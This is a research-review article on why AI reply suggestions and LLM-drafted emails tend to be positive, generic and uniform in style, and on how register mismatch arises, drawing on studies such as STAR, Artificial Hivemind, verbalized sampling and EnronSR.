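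The replies in a shortlist of 15 may also all mean the same thing, and then no method of choosing among them can produce suggestions that differ in meaning. In *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems* (2023), Towle and Zhou therefore trained a language model, STAR, to choose directly from the full list, picking each reply based on the message and the replies it had already picked. No collection of ideal reply sets existed for training, so they made one by running a slower version of SimSR offline, with 100 candidates and 100 simulated replies. For the message "Hi, Kenny. Let's go for a drink", SimSR suggested "let's go!", "ok, let's go" and "ok. let's get something to drink". STAR suggested "ok. let's go", "you want something to drink?" and "good idea". The matching model had ranked the last two 89th and 105th.

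On three dialogue datasets, STAR's replies scored 5.1% to 17.9% higher for relevance than those of the best competing method, and 0.5% to 63.1% higher for diversity. When Towle and Zhou trained it to predict replies separately, its sets on Reddit became more than ten times as repetitive. But neither set in the drink example includes a refusal, so Kenny still has to type one.

Recent work on sets of suggestions is often about AI assistants that suggest what the user might ask next. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) found that tuning these suggestions for click rate made them more relevant but less diverse. This seems to contradict the results from Google and Skype, where variety raised clicks. A likely reason is that training on the clicks for each suggestion rewards popular suggestions individually, whereas Google and Skype counted clicks on whole sets.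 *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a model on conversations with intent labels, so that its suggestions together cover what the user may want, and measures clicks on the whole set.

### The tilt towards yes

Kannan and colleagues added the forced refusals because their network strongly favoured positive replies and gave low scores to replies like "I can't make it". They suggest that people accept more often than they refuse in email, and that those who refuse often prefer less direct wording. The second reason works like the landlord example. Suppose that 60% of people accept an invitation, using 20 equally common wordings, and 40% refuse, using 400 equally common wordings because they add reasons such as a dentist's appointment or a sick child. Each acceptance then has a probability of 0.03 and each refusal 0.001, so the 20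 most likely replies are all acceptances, even though 40% of people refuse.

Suggestions in products tilt positive. In *AI-Supported Messaging*, Hohenstein and Jung (2018) found that 43.8% of Allo's suggestions were positive and only 3.95% negative, according to Robertson and colleagues, who describe the study as small. Some of the tilt reflects ordinary language, since linguists have long found that people use positive words more often than negative ones. Clicks may reinforce it, because Outlook's users prefer positive replies, but click logs can't show how many people wanted a refusal that the system never offered.

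A blogger described the effect in *The Danger Of GMail's "Smart Replies"* (2018). When an email proposed that the blogger do something, Gmail suggested the replies "Sounds like a good idea", "I like that idea" and "Yes, I agree". Under the 2016 rule, a refusal should have replaced the third. The system may not have counted either of the first two as clearly affirmative, or Google may have dropped the rule by then. A recipient could agree with one tap but would have had to type any doubts about the proposal.

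### What suggestions do to a conversation

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, ran two experiments on how such suggestions affect the people who use them and those who receive them. In the first, 219 pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each chatted until they agreed on three ways the site could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly chose, separately for each person, whether to show Google's suggestions, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

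The suggestions made up 14.3% of the messages people sent, and having them available led people to send 10.2% more messages per minute. Hohenstein and colleagues then studied how a person's use of suggestions changed their partner's opinion of them. Directly comparing people who tap many suggestions with people who type could mislead, because they may differ in other ways, so the researchers relied on the random assignment instead. The assignment could affect the partner's opinion only by changing how many suggestions the person sent, so any difference in opinion between the assigned groups must come from that.

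In this analysis, people who used more suggestions seemed more cooperative to their partners, who also felt closer to them. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the published figures imply a 95% interval for cooperation of roughly 3 to 29 points.

By contrast, the more people suspected their partner of using suggestions, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated that partner, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. People were poor at guessing (the correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22). Suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings, since a partner who seems cold may also seem automated. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, concludes from a wider set of studies that people react less to AI itself than to the impression that someone has handed over the effort of writing.

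The second experiment varied the tone of the suggestions. Another 291 pairs saw Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones, or none. Software rated the emotional tone of their messages from −1 to 1. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with Google's or with positive ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. Google's suggestions had much the same effect as the positive set, but the experiment found no significant difference in tone between Google's suggestions and no suggestions (p = 0.58). When the researchers left out messages sent by tapping a suggestion, the differences between the groups almost disappeared.

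So people who tap a suggestion also send its tone, but there is less evidence that suggestions change what people type. In the first experiment, people typed more positive messages when their partner used more suggestions (p = 0.031), but being shown suggestions had no clear effect on what they typed. An earlier laboratory study of 35 pairs by Mieczkowski and colleagues is consistent with this. Naaman's slides, *My AI must have been broken*, cite it as confirming a shift towards positive language, while *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) notes that the shift did not extend to messages people wrote themselves.

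The negative suggestions in the second experiment were also a poor model of a forced refusal. The program picked them at random, regardless of what the partner had just written, from a list that included "No you are not". Someone who taps "Sorry, I can't make it" because it is true would have refused anyway.

In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), participants chatted with a stranger who was secretly working for the researchers and steered the conversation to agreement or failure. Participants trusted the stranger more when they used Allo, which suggested replies, than when they used an ordinary messaging app. When a conversation with suggestions failed, they put some of the blame on the AI and less on the stranger.

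### Varied but still generic

"Yes", "No" and "Maybe" have different intents, share no words, and together cover nearly every answer to a yes-or-no question. They would do well on most measures of diversity, but all three are generic. STAR's "good idea" differs from "ok. let's go", but it is also generic because it would fit almost any proposal.

These methods compare suggestions with one another, so they can reject a repeated reply but not a generic one. Trying to serve as many users as possible can even favour generic replies. "Yes" suits the 70% of tenants who will have someone at home, but "Yes, I'll be in until noon" might suit only 20%. If the system adds "No" and "What time?", the three suggestions cover 90% of tenants, but the landlord may still have to write back to ask when someone will be there.

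## Why assistants built on large language models still sound alike

An assistant built on a large language model can use the whole thread to draft a reply to the landlord's email, confirming that someone will be home on Thursday. Such drafts are alike in the parts that depend least on the message: the opening line, the order of the points and a tone of polite concern.

"I hope this email finds you well" is a familiar example of how these assistants sound alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested the next few words while people wrote to a boss asking for two weeks' leave. "Finds you well" was among its three most frequent three-word suggestions, and the other two were about the leave. In *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of eight people who tried AI email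 tools complained that language models always open with a version of this line, which the participant always replaced.

A draft like this is specific as a whole, but its first line is generic. Scoring by mutual information would not remove that line. An email's score is the sum of its parts' contributions, and at λ = 1, a sentence that is as common after this message as after any other contributes about zero. The draft therefore scores about equally high with or without the line.

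*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) includes two requests for leave that current commercial models wrote in opposite styles, one direct and one full of apologies. Both make the request, explain about a friend's wedding, acknowledge the boss's policy on short notice and promise a handover, in that order. The shared scenario explains some of this similarity, but not the matching order.

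Tone is the best documented of the three. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, built a game in which the player is a human resources officer who has to write awkward emails, such as one refusing a new employee a private office. They collected over 600 emails from people and models, and had a model rate each one for formality and empathy. The models' emails mostly rated high on both, while the human ones varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, its tone also became more formal and empathetic. Some of the variation in the human emails came from players who failed repeatedly and became curt, so people at work might vary less.

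Asking for another tone did not always help. Nguyen and colleagues told one model, Qwen 3 30B, to make its emails as cold and informal as possible, and it failed until they showed it human examples. Its perplexity was 39.0 on people's cold, informal emails and 2.4 on its own attempts, meaning that it predicted the human wording much less well.

### How preference training sharpens a habit

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, companies add preference training, among other steps. Judges compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a score r(x, y) for each reply y to message x. The language model then learns to write replies with high scores. Because it might otherwise drift into nonsense that happens to score well, the training also penalises it for departing from the base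 model. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log [P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)]

Here P₀ is the base model's probability, P is the new model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Both averages are over the replies the new model writes.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This means that r(x, y) − β log [P(y|x) / P₀(y|x)] must be the same number for every reply. Rearranging gives

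P(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". So the new model keeps the base model's habits and multiplies them by a factor for quality. A reply that scores β higher than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked what happens if judges also have a taste for familiar text. They split the reward into two parts, which in simplified form are

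r(x, y) = u(x, y) + t log P₀(y|x)

The first part, u, is how useful the reply really is. The second uses the base model's probability as a measure of familiarity, and t is the strength of the judges' taste for it. Putting this into the optimum gives

P(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x)^(1 + t/β) × e^(u(x, y)/β)

Any positive t raises the base probability to a power above 1, which makes common replies more common and rare ones rarer. If t equals β, the power is 2.

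In the landlord example, "Thanks!" is 8.6 times as likely as each useful wording before training, and about 73 times as likely after training with an exponent of 2. Random sampling then no longer offers much protection against the generic reply either. Leaving aside the assorted other replies, the 100 useful wordings together had 92% of the probability before training and "Thanks!" had 8%. With an exponent of 2, the useful wordings have 58% and "Thanks!" has 42%. With an exponent of 3, "Thanks!" has 86%.

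That calculation ignores usefulness, and judges would mark "Thanks!" down because it doesn't answer the question. If its usefulness score is more than about 4.3β below that of the real answer, each wording of the answer becomes more likely than "Thanks!" (4.3 is the natural logarithm of 73). This would explain why the sameness has moved from replies that ignore the question to choices that judges think equally good, such as how to open an email. The reward eliminates the first kind, but the exponent still amplifies the base model's preferences among the second. If the base model opens 30% of its emails with "I hope this email finds you well" and 10% with each of seven other lines, an exponent of 2 raises the first line's share to 56%, and an exponent of 4 raises it to 92%.

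Zhang and colleagues looked for this taste in HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of t was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

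This is good evidence that the taste exists, but it doesn't give the exponent for any product. The estimates use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, and β varies from one developer to another. Equally correct replies can also differ in usefulness. If familiar phrasing is easier to read, the judges were partly rewarding a real merit.

Ratings can favour politeness as well as familiarity. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two studies in which people talked to one of four versions of the same model. In one study, 198 participants used it for feedback on emails they had drafted. They rated the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. Although these ratings concern the assistant's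 manner towards its user rather than the tone of a draft, a company that trained on them would get a gentler assistant whether or not gentleness improved anyone's writing.

Language models can also act as judges. Nguyen and colleagues had ten models judge the emails from their game and found that larger models agreed with one another more, with agreement reaching about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If companies use such models as judges during training, their assistants will probably learn similar preferences.

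The formula explains why a model exaggerates its base model's habits. It explains why models from different companies share the same habits only if their base models were already alike. That is plausible, since base models are trained on much the same public text, some of which now comes from other models.

Narrowing is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data. Fine-tuning, which means further training on example outputs, brought variety closer to the level in the examples, whether it started too high or too low. The paper acknowledges that preference training reduces variety, so its evidence against narrowing mainly applies to the earlier step, in which a model learns to imitate good responses.

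### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most prominent measurement. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times, with sampling settings that should allow variety. The researchers then used another model to turn the answers into vectors, which they compared by cosine similarity.

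When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, used several of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary phone case.

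Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But most random pairs answer different requests, so they share neither a topic nor a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison on answers shared by the original team. They selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, though less than the first comparison implied. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the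 scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, much as in the original study, so newer models don't seem to have become more varied. When asked 750 times for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers, down from 90.2% in the original study's data.

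People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody knows how many would do so if asked today. A model that produces this metaphor four times out of five may be using it more often than people do, or about as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers to find out, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

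The email study by Nguyen and colleagues includes human answers to the same tasks, so it is better evidence of narrowing, at least for tone. *Do LLMs write like humans?*, a study of grammar by Reinhart and colleagues summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), also includes human answers. Six models continued 500-word passages by human writers, and the researchers counted 66 features of grammar and style. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses ("ensuring a smooth handover") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("completion", "availability"), 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

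Given a passage by a human or one of the six models, a program also identified the source correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing among the seven. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six language models likewise fell into separate clusters by style. Models can therefore share ideas, a polite tone and certain constructions while differing in their verbal habits. Someone who gets forty emails a day probably notices the similarities more, since few recipients could name the model behind a draft.

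### What happens to people's writing

Users can edit a model's suggestions, so its sameness may not reach the finished text. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested whether it does. In the study, 38 hired writers produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3 (a base model), and a third with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it helped with, and writers accepted about 70% of its suggestions.

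| How people wrote | Overlap between the main points of different essays | Share of five-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 99.1% |
| With GPT-3 | 0.158 | 98.8% |
| With InstructGPT | 0.166 | 97.7% |

Overlap was significantly higher with InstructGPT than in either of the other groups, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. This fits the argument that preference training narrows output, but InstructGPT had also learned from example answers written by people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. The rise in overlap was only about 8%, and the sentences the writers typed themselves were no more alike than usual.

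The effects grow as the model contributes more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with language models had half as many pronouns as those they wrote alone, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the models made only minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31% to 56%, whereas human editors usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A similar loss of pronouns would matter more in email, which is mostly about what "I" will do for "you".

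There are signs of the same change outside experiments. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts on several online platforms became more uniform in complexity when ChatGPT arrived, and that greater use of language models predicted less variety later. Other things changed on those platforms too, so the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. But in a companion experiment, when language models polished human texts, they kept the meaning and reduced the differences in style.

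Agarwal and colleagues studied whose style people move towards when they write with AI suggestions. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, including an email requesting leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like Americans, even describing their own food and festivals as an outsider might. They also had to alter suggestions in slightly more of their texts than the Americans did. Because only one of the texts was an email, the study is better evidence about short essays than about correspondence.

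In a study limited to email, Sakai and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language: one unaided, one with a complete, direct draft available, and one with a complete draft that was indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and apology per 100 words.

| Writers | Average change with the direct draft | Average change with the indirect draft |
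|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 fewer markers | 0.23 (size of change) |
| American | 0.53 (size of change) | 4.90 more markers |

Japanese participants wrote more indirectly than Americans when unaided, and each group's style shifted most when the draft clashed with it. This is partly because participants kept so much of the draft that it supplied between 87% and 95% of the words in the emails they submitted. The final emails were always close to the draft, so participants whose own style differed most from it shifted most.

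The study's statistical model predicts the change in marker count from a person's unaided email to their AI-assisted one. For each extra marker in the unaided email, this change was lower by 0.93, so the AI-assisted email contained only about 0.07 more markers. Very little of the writer's own style survived. Some of this loss would have happened anyway, because each email dealt with a different situation, and people who apologise a lot in one email may not do so in the next.

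The researchers probably enlarged the effect by picking the drafts with the greatest contrast in style and leaving out people who had not asked for a draft both times. This excluded more than a third of the American participants, some of whom explained that they wanted to write from how they really felt. The experiment also had no real boss, and people may edit more carefully when one will read the email.

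### Raising the temperature

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the program picks a word. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 2 should undo an exponent of 2. Applied to whole replies, it would give

P(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) × e^(u(x, y)/2β)

The base model's tendencies return to their original strength, but the reward for usefulness is also halved, so "Thanks!" recovers some of the probability it lost. In practice, programs apply temperature one word at a time, so high settings also make improbable words more likely and tend to produce incoherent text.

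Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards words that are much less probable than the leading one. The share of cases with a similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%. They took this as a sign that changing the decoding is not enough and that developers should also change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p was a poor test. They reanalyzed the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors and found no gain in variety over ordinary sampling. Neither team tested email replies.

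### Asking for several answers at once

Rewording the request is easier, and a company can do it in the product's hidden instructions, so users don't have to. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five alternatives, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five made the answers more varied by most measures. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the share of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The test didn't measure quality, so some of the more unusual answers may just have been harder to understand.

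Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each. If a model is asked for one joke about coffee, its most likely response is the joke it produces most often, but if it is asked for a range of jokes with probabilities, its most likely response is a varied list. The table compares this method with asking for one answer at a time and asking for a plain list. The automatic score runs from 0 to 100, and the human ratings of how different two answers were run from 1 to 4.

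| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic score, asking for a plain list produces well over half of the gain in every task. Asking for probabilities as well adds more for poems and stories than for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), by another team, found no benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o listed up to 50 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities to the request changed its coverage score from 89.8% to 84.3% with one prompt format and from 68.1% to 68.6% with another.

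Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, according to a model that graded the writing, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Having the writing model reason first improved quality on larger models. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety.

The test closest to reply suggestion was a simulation in which models played people being persuaded to donate to a charity. Researchers compared the results with 200 real conversations. When the models listed several possible replies at each turn, the donations were closer to the real ones, and the replies had more substance and less filler, but they were still harder to read than what people write. The simulation aimed to imitate a range of people, whereas a reply suggestion has to suit one person.

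These results carry over to reply suggestion only to a limited extent, because any good joke about coffee will do, but a reply has to be true of the person sending it. A low-probability reply to a landlord might be a refusal, which some tenants need, or it might mention a dentist's appointment that doesn't exist, so users would have to check every detail. Varying the wording is less risky than varying the content, but the automatic scores in these tests measure differences in meaning.

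Giving each person several different suggestions also doesn't guarantee that people's emails will differ from one another. If every tenant sees the same five drafts and taps the first, the landlord will receive the same email from all of them. Choosing the first draft at random from those that suit the user would help, but it would sometimes put a weaker draft first.

### Rewarding variety in training

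Developers can also change the reward. If judges' taste adds t log P₀(y|x) to it, subtracting the same amount would bring the exponent back to 1. Subtracting more would push it below 1, and the model would start to favour replies that were unlikely under its base model. Choosing how much to subtract is difficult in much the same way as choosing λ in mutual-information scoring, except that correcting a wrong value here requires retraining.

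The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods for keeping responses varied. DivPO selects training examples so that good but rare responses are kept. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. A third method gives more weight to unique answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains a model with special markers, each meant to prompt a different way of answering. It measures quality and variety together, which it says most evaluations fail to do.

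These methods grew out of creative writing and problem solving, where varied attempts are clearly useful. *PRISM* (2026), for example, keeps a model's attempts at mathematics and programming problems varied so that the model has more to learn from in later training. For such problems, a program can check a proof or run code and discard the failures. In reply suggestion, only the user can check the drafts, and they lose more time on an unusual draft they delete than on a dull one they send. Before using a novelty reward for email, a developer would need to test whether people send the more varied drafts, how much they edit them, and whether recipients like them better. Tools that learn a writer's style avoid part of the problem because they aim to match one person's habits rather than to increase variety in general.

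## Why a suggestion can be in the wrong register

Reply suggestions can be varied and specific, yet all be too formal or too casual for the person who wrote. How formal a reply should be depends on the user's relationship with that person, and a short message often reveals little about it. "Are you free at three?" might come from a close friend or from the head of the department.

### Averaging over relationships

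Let r stand for the relationship. A model that sees only the message x has no direct access to r, so its probability for a reply y is an average over all the relationships that might lie behind the message:

P(y|x) = Σ P(r|x) × P(y|x, r), with the sum running over every relationship r

P(r|x) is the probability of each relationship given the words of the message, and P(y|x, r) is how often people in that relationship send reply y to this message. The formula is a basic rule of probability, so a bigger network or more training data can make the average more accurate, but the result is still an average over relationships.

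Suppose 80% of the people who receive "Are you free at three?" get it from a friend and 20% from a manager.

| Reply | To a friend | To a manager | Average, P(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yep, what's up?" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.162 |
| "Yes" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| "Yes, I am available at three" | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.044 |

A program that ranks replies by likelihood suggests "Yep, what's up?" to everyone, although only 1% of people would send it to a manager. It ranks the reply that people most often send to managers last. Drawing a reply at random doesn't solve the problem, because the program would then suggest "Yep, what's up?" for 16% of messages from managers instead of 1%.

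Which reply ranks first depends on the mix of relationships. If half of these messages came from managers, the averages would be 0.105, 0.120 and 0.103, and "Yes" would come first. It ranks first whenever friends send between about 41% and 58% of the messages, because it is the only reply that both groups use often. A system that doesn't know the relationship can therefore suggest a reply in the wrong register for the minority when one group dominates, and a neutral, generic reply when no group does.

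### What Smart Reply discarded

Clues in an email can change P(r|x). Suppose managers open with "Hi Jordan," 60% of the time and friends 10% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a message that opens this way has a 40% chance of coming from a friend, down from 80%. If the greeting matters only as a clue to the relationship, "Yep, what's up?" drops from first place to last as its average falls to 0.086, while "Yes" stays at 0.120 and "Yes, I am available at three" rises to 0.122.

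Kannan and colleagues removed greetings, sign-offs and names from both the training data and incoming mail, so the network could never learn how people answer a formal greeting. Deleting quoted text also removed the user's own earlier messages to the same person, which are probably the best guide to how the two usually write. Some of this was done because a network learns little from a name it will rarely see again, and because Google kept only frequent words to protect privacy.

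The triggering model's information about the sender would have been a crude guide to register anyway, because a manager and a best friend are both likely to be in the user's address book, and the user has probably replied to both before.

According to a New Yorker article quoted in The Awl's *Love Communicated*, the system made the same suggestions for a boss as for a long-lost sibling. The article also quotes Gawley, of the Google team, who said the prototype suggested "I love you" because the company's testers were very affectionate and often used the phrase. Google Research had said that the phrase is common in email generally. If Gawley was right and the network had learned from mail like the testers' own, its suggestions reflected the relationships of an unusually affectionate group.

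In May 2022, Gmail's reply suggestions still didn't seem to depend on the sender. For *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) sent the same message from different accounts and got identical suggestions each time. When they varied the recipient instead, the suggestions were usually the same but occasionally differed, and the amount of past mail in the account made some difference. They had only just created the accounts, so the test can't rule out that Gmail adjusts its suggestions for someone the user has written to for years.

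### One register for everyone

A system that chooses from a vetted list of replies can avoid the worst errors without information about the relationship. But a reply taken off the list is never suggested to any user. If the list leaves out "Yep, what's up?", the top suggestion becomes "Yes". That offends nobody, but friends lose the reply they would have sent most often, just as couples lost "thanks hon!"

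Reviewers also vet each reply on its own, so they can miss the many replies that are wrong only for a particular reader. They can catch "Leave me alone" because it is risky with almost anyone. "Yeah, I can." isn't objectionable in itself, and it was on Google's list. Removing every reply that doesn't suit all readers would leave very little besides "Yes", "No" and "Thank you".

### Why mutual information doesn't help

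Bringing in the relationship would add another factor to mutual-information scoring:

P(y|x, r) / P(y) = [P(y|x) / P(y)] × [P(y|x, r) / P(y|x)]

The left-hand side is how much more probable a reply becomes once both the message and the relationship are known. The first bracket is the ratio that mutual-information scoring uses. The second bracket corrects for the relationship, and a program cannot compute it without r. The table gives all three values for a message from a manager, using the 80% and 20% mix and invented priors.

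| Reply | Prior, P(y) | Ratio from the text | Correction for a manager | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yep, what's up?" | 0.002 | 81 | 0.06 | 5 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| "Yes, I am available at three" | 0.001 | 44 | 4.5 | 200 |

Scoring by the ratio, still from the text alone, keeps the casual reply first and widens its lead over "Yes" from 1.35 times to 13.5 times. Neutral replies are common because they suit many relationships, so penalising common replies favours wording that suits only some of them. When friends and managers each send half the messages, "Yes" has the highest likelihood, but "Yes, I am available at three" has the highest ratio, so the system would suggest it for replies to both groups.

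According to Google's explanation, which Fortune (2015) reprinted, its correction favoured replies with "high affinity to the original message", but such replies may not suit the person who sent the message.

### What people object to

Robertson and colleagues started by interviewing 15 employees of a large North American technology company about how they write email and what they think of suggested replies. The interviews raised five kinds of problem:

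- **Overly positive replies.** Only one person mentioned seeing a lot of these, and that person didn't mind.
- **Emotionally dissonant replies.** One interviewee described an email about a death that drew the suggestion "that's great news".
- **Cultural mismatches.** Some people expect more than "okay yes", and Spanish has a formal "you" whose misuse can cause annoyance.
- **Assumptions about gender**, such as calling an unnamed doctor "he".
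- **Politeness that depends on context.** One person found about half of the suggestions impolite because they were so curt, and another had seen suggestions that were too personal for work.

Knowing the relationship would help most with politeness, but a fixed label such as "manager" would miss how people change their writing as a thread goes on. The interviewees said they dropped greetings after the first few messages, copied the other person's habits, and added a signature when someone new joined.

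The researchers assembled 132 pairs of email and reply, with 18 to 20 for each of seven kinds of fault. More than half of the replies were unaltered suggestions that a large email provider was using in April 2019, and nearly a third were slightly edited ones, so a curated list can still contain many faulty replies. Each pair appeared with six different senders, both with and without a greeting and sign-off. Six people judged each combination, and 259 judges gave 9,504 ratings in all. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was, and whether they would send it unchanged.

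| Stated sender of the email | Replies that judges would send unchanged |
|---|---|
| Parent | 39.6% |
| Sibling | 39.2% |
| Mentor | 36.4% |
| Supervisor | 35.6% |

Friends and coworkers came in between. Judges also rated replies to supervisors the least appropriate. That difference was statistically significant, but the sender did not significantly affect the other four ratings. The overall gap is small partly because many of the replies were bad answers no matter who had sent the message. Among the replies chosen for being unprofessional, judges were 5–11% less likely to send one to a supervisor, coworker or mentor than to a friend, parent or sibling.

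The evidence for the overall gap is weaker than the published statistics imply. With 1,584 ratings per sender, a simple comparison of parents and supervisors gives about a 2% chance of seeing so large a difference by luck, and even that is too low because they are the two extremes of six senders. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 3,668, which is far too large to come from a four-point gap in 9,504 ratings, so it may measure something other than the difference between senders. The appropriateness ratings and the results for unprofessional replies better support the claim that the relationship matters when the text stays the same.

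Adding "Hi Jordan," and a sign-off to the email had no significant effect on any rating, and made judges only 0.6% less likely to send the reply unchanged. The judges already knew from the header who the sender was, so the greeting gave them no new information. A system that doesn't know the sender could still learn something from a greeting.

The judges also rewrote 70% of the replies, and 73% of those to supervisors. They were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them. Impolite replies grew by an average of 6.9 words, and the most common additions included "thanks" and "sorry". One judge said that sending one of the replies "would likely get you fired". People may be more careful in an experiment about appropriate replies than in their own inboxes, but the edits clearly tended to make replies longer and more polite. A three-word suggestion is too short to include the reason or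 apology that a tactful refusal needs.

Judges in the experiment rated some faults as worse than the wrong register. They rated dissonant replies the least appropriate of all, below impolite ones, and confusing replies below unprofessional ones.

The researchers had also looked at click logs from Outlook, covering 2.8 million sets of three suggestions from May and June 2019. The suggestions users saw were shorter and more positive than the list they came from, and the ones they clicked were slightly shorter and more positive still. The link between positivity and click rate was tiny (correlations of 0.06 and 0.08 on one measure, and none on another). To protect privacy, the researchers did not look at the emails, so they couldn't tell from the logs whether users avoided casual replies when answering their managers. A click rate for the whole service has the same limitation, because a reply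 that suits most senders can do well on average and still embarrass the few who send it to the wrong person.

### Google's suggestions beside real replies

Shay and colleagues built EnronSR to compare Gmail's suggestions with what people had written. They used emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, dated 1998 to 2002, which became public after a US government case against the company. They created a Gmail account for each employee, sent 20,058 of the old messages in their original order, and recorded the suggestions. Because many messages had several recipients, the accounts received 34,626 emails.

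Gmail offered no suggestions for 64% of the emails that the employees had answered, and 60% of its suggestions were for emails they had not answered. For the 3,406 emails with both suggestions and a human reply, the suggestions averaged 3.2 words, while the first sentence of the human replies averaged 10.1. About 81% of the suggestions were positive in tone, and human replies were negative twice as often as Gmail's. When one employee wrote "I do not want my name in the article", Gmail suggested "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me."

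To compare meaning, the researchers turned the replies into vectors and measured the cosine similarity between each human reply and the closest of the three suggestions, which averaged only 0.25. In 2,408 emails for which they knew both people's roles, similarity was highest, at 0.29, when employees were answering someone more senior. It was about 0.05 lower for answers to subordinates and 0.06 lower for answers to colleagues of equal rank.

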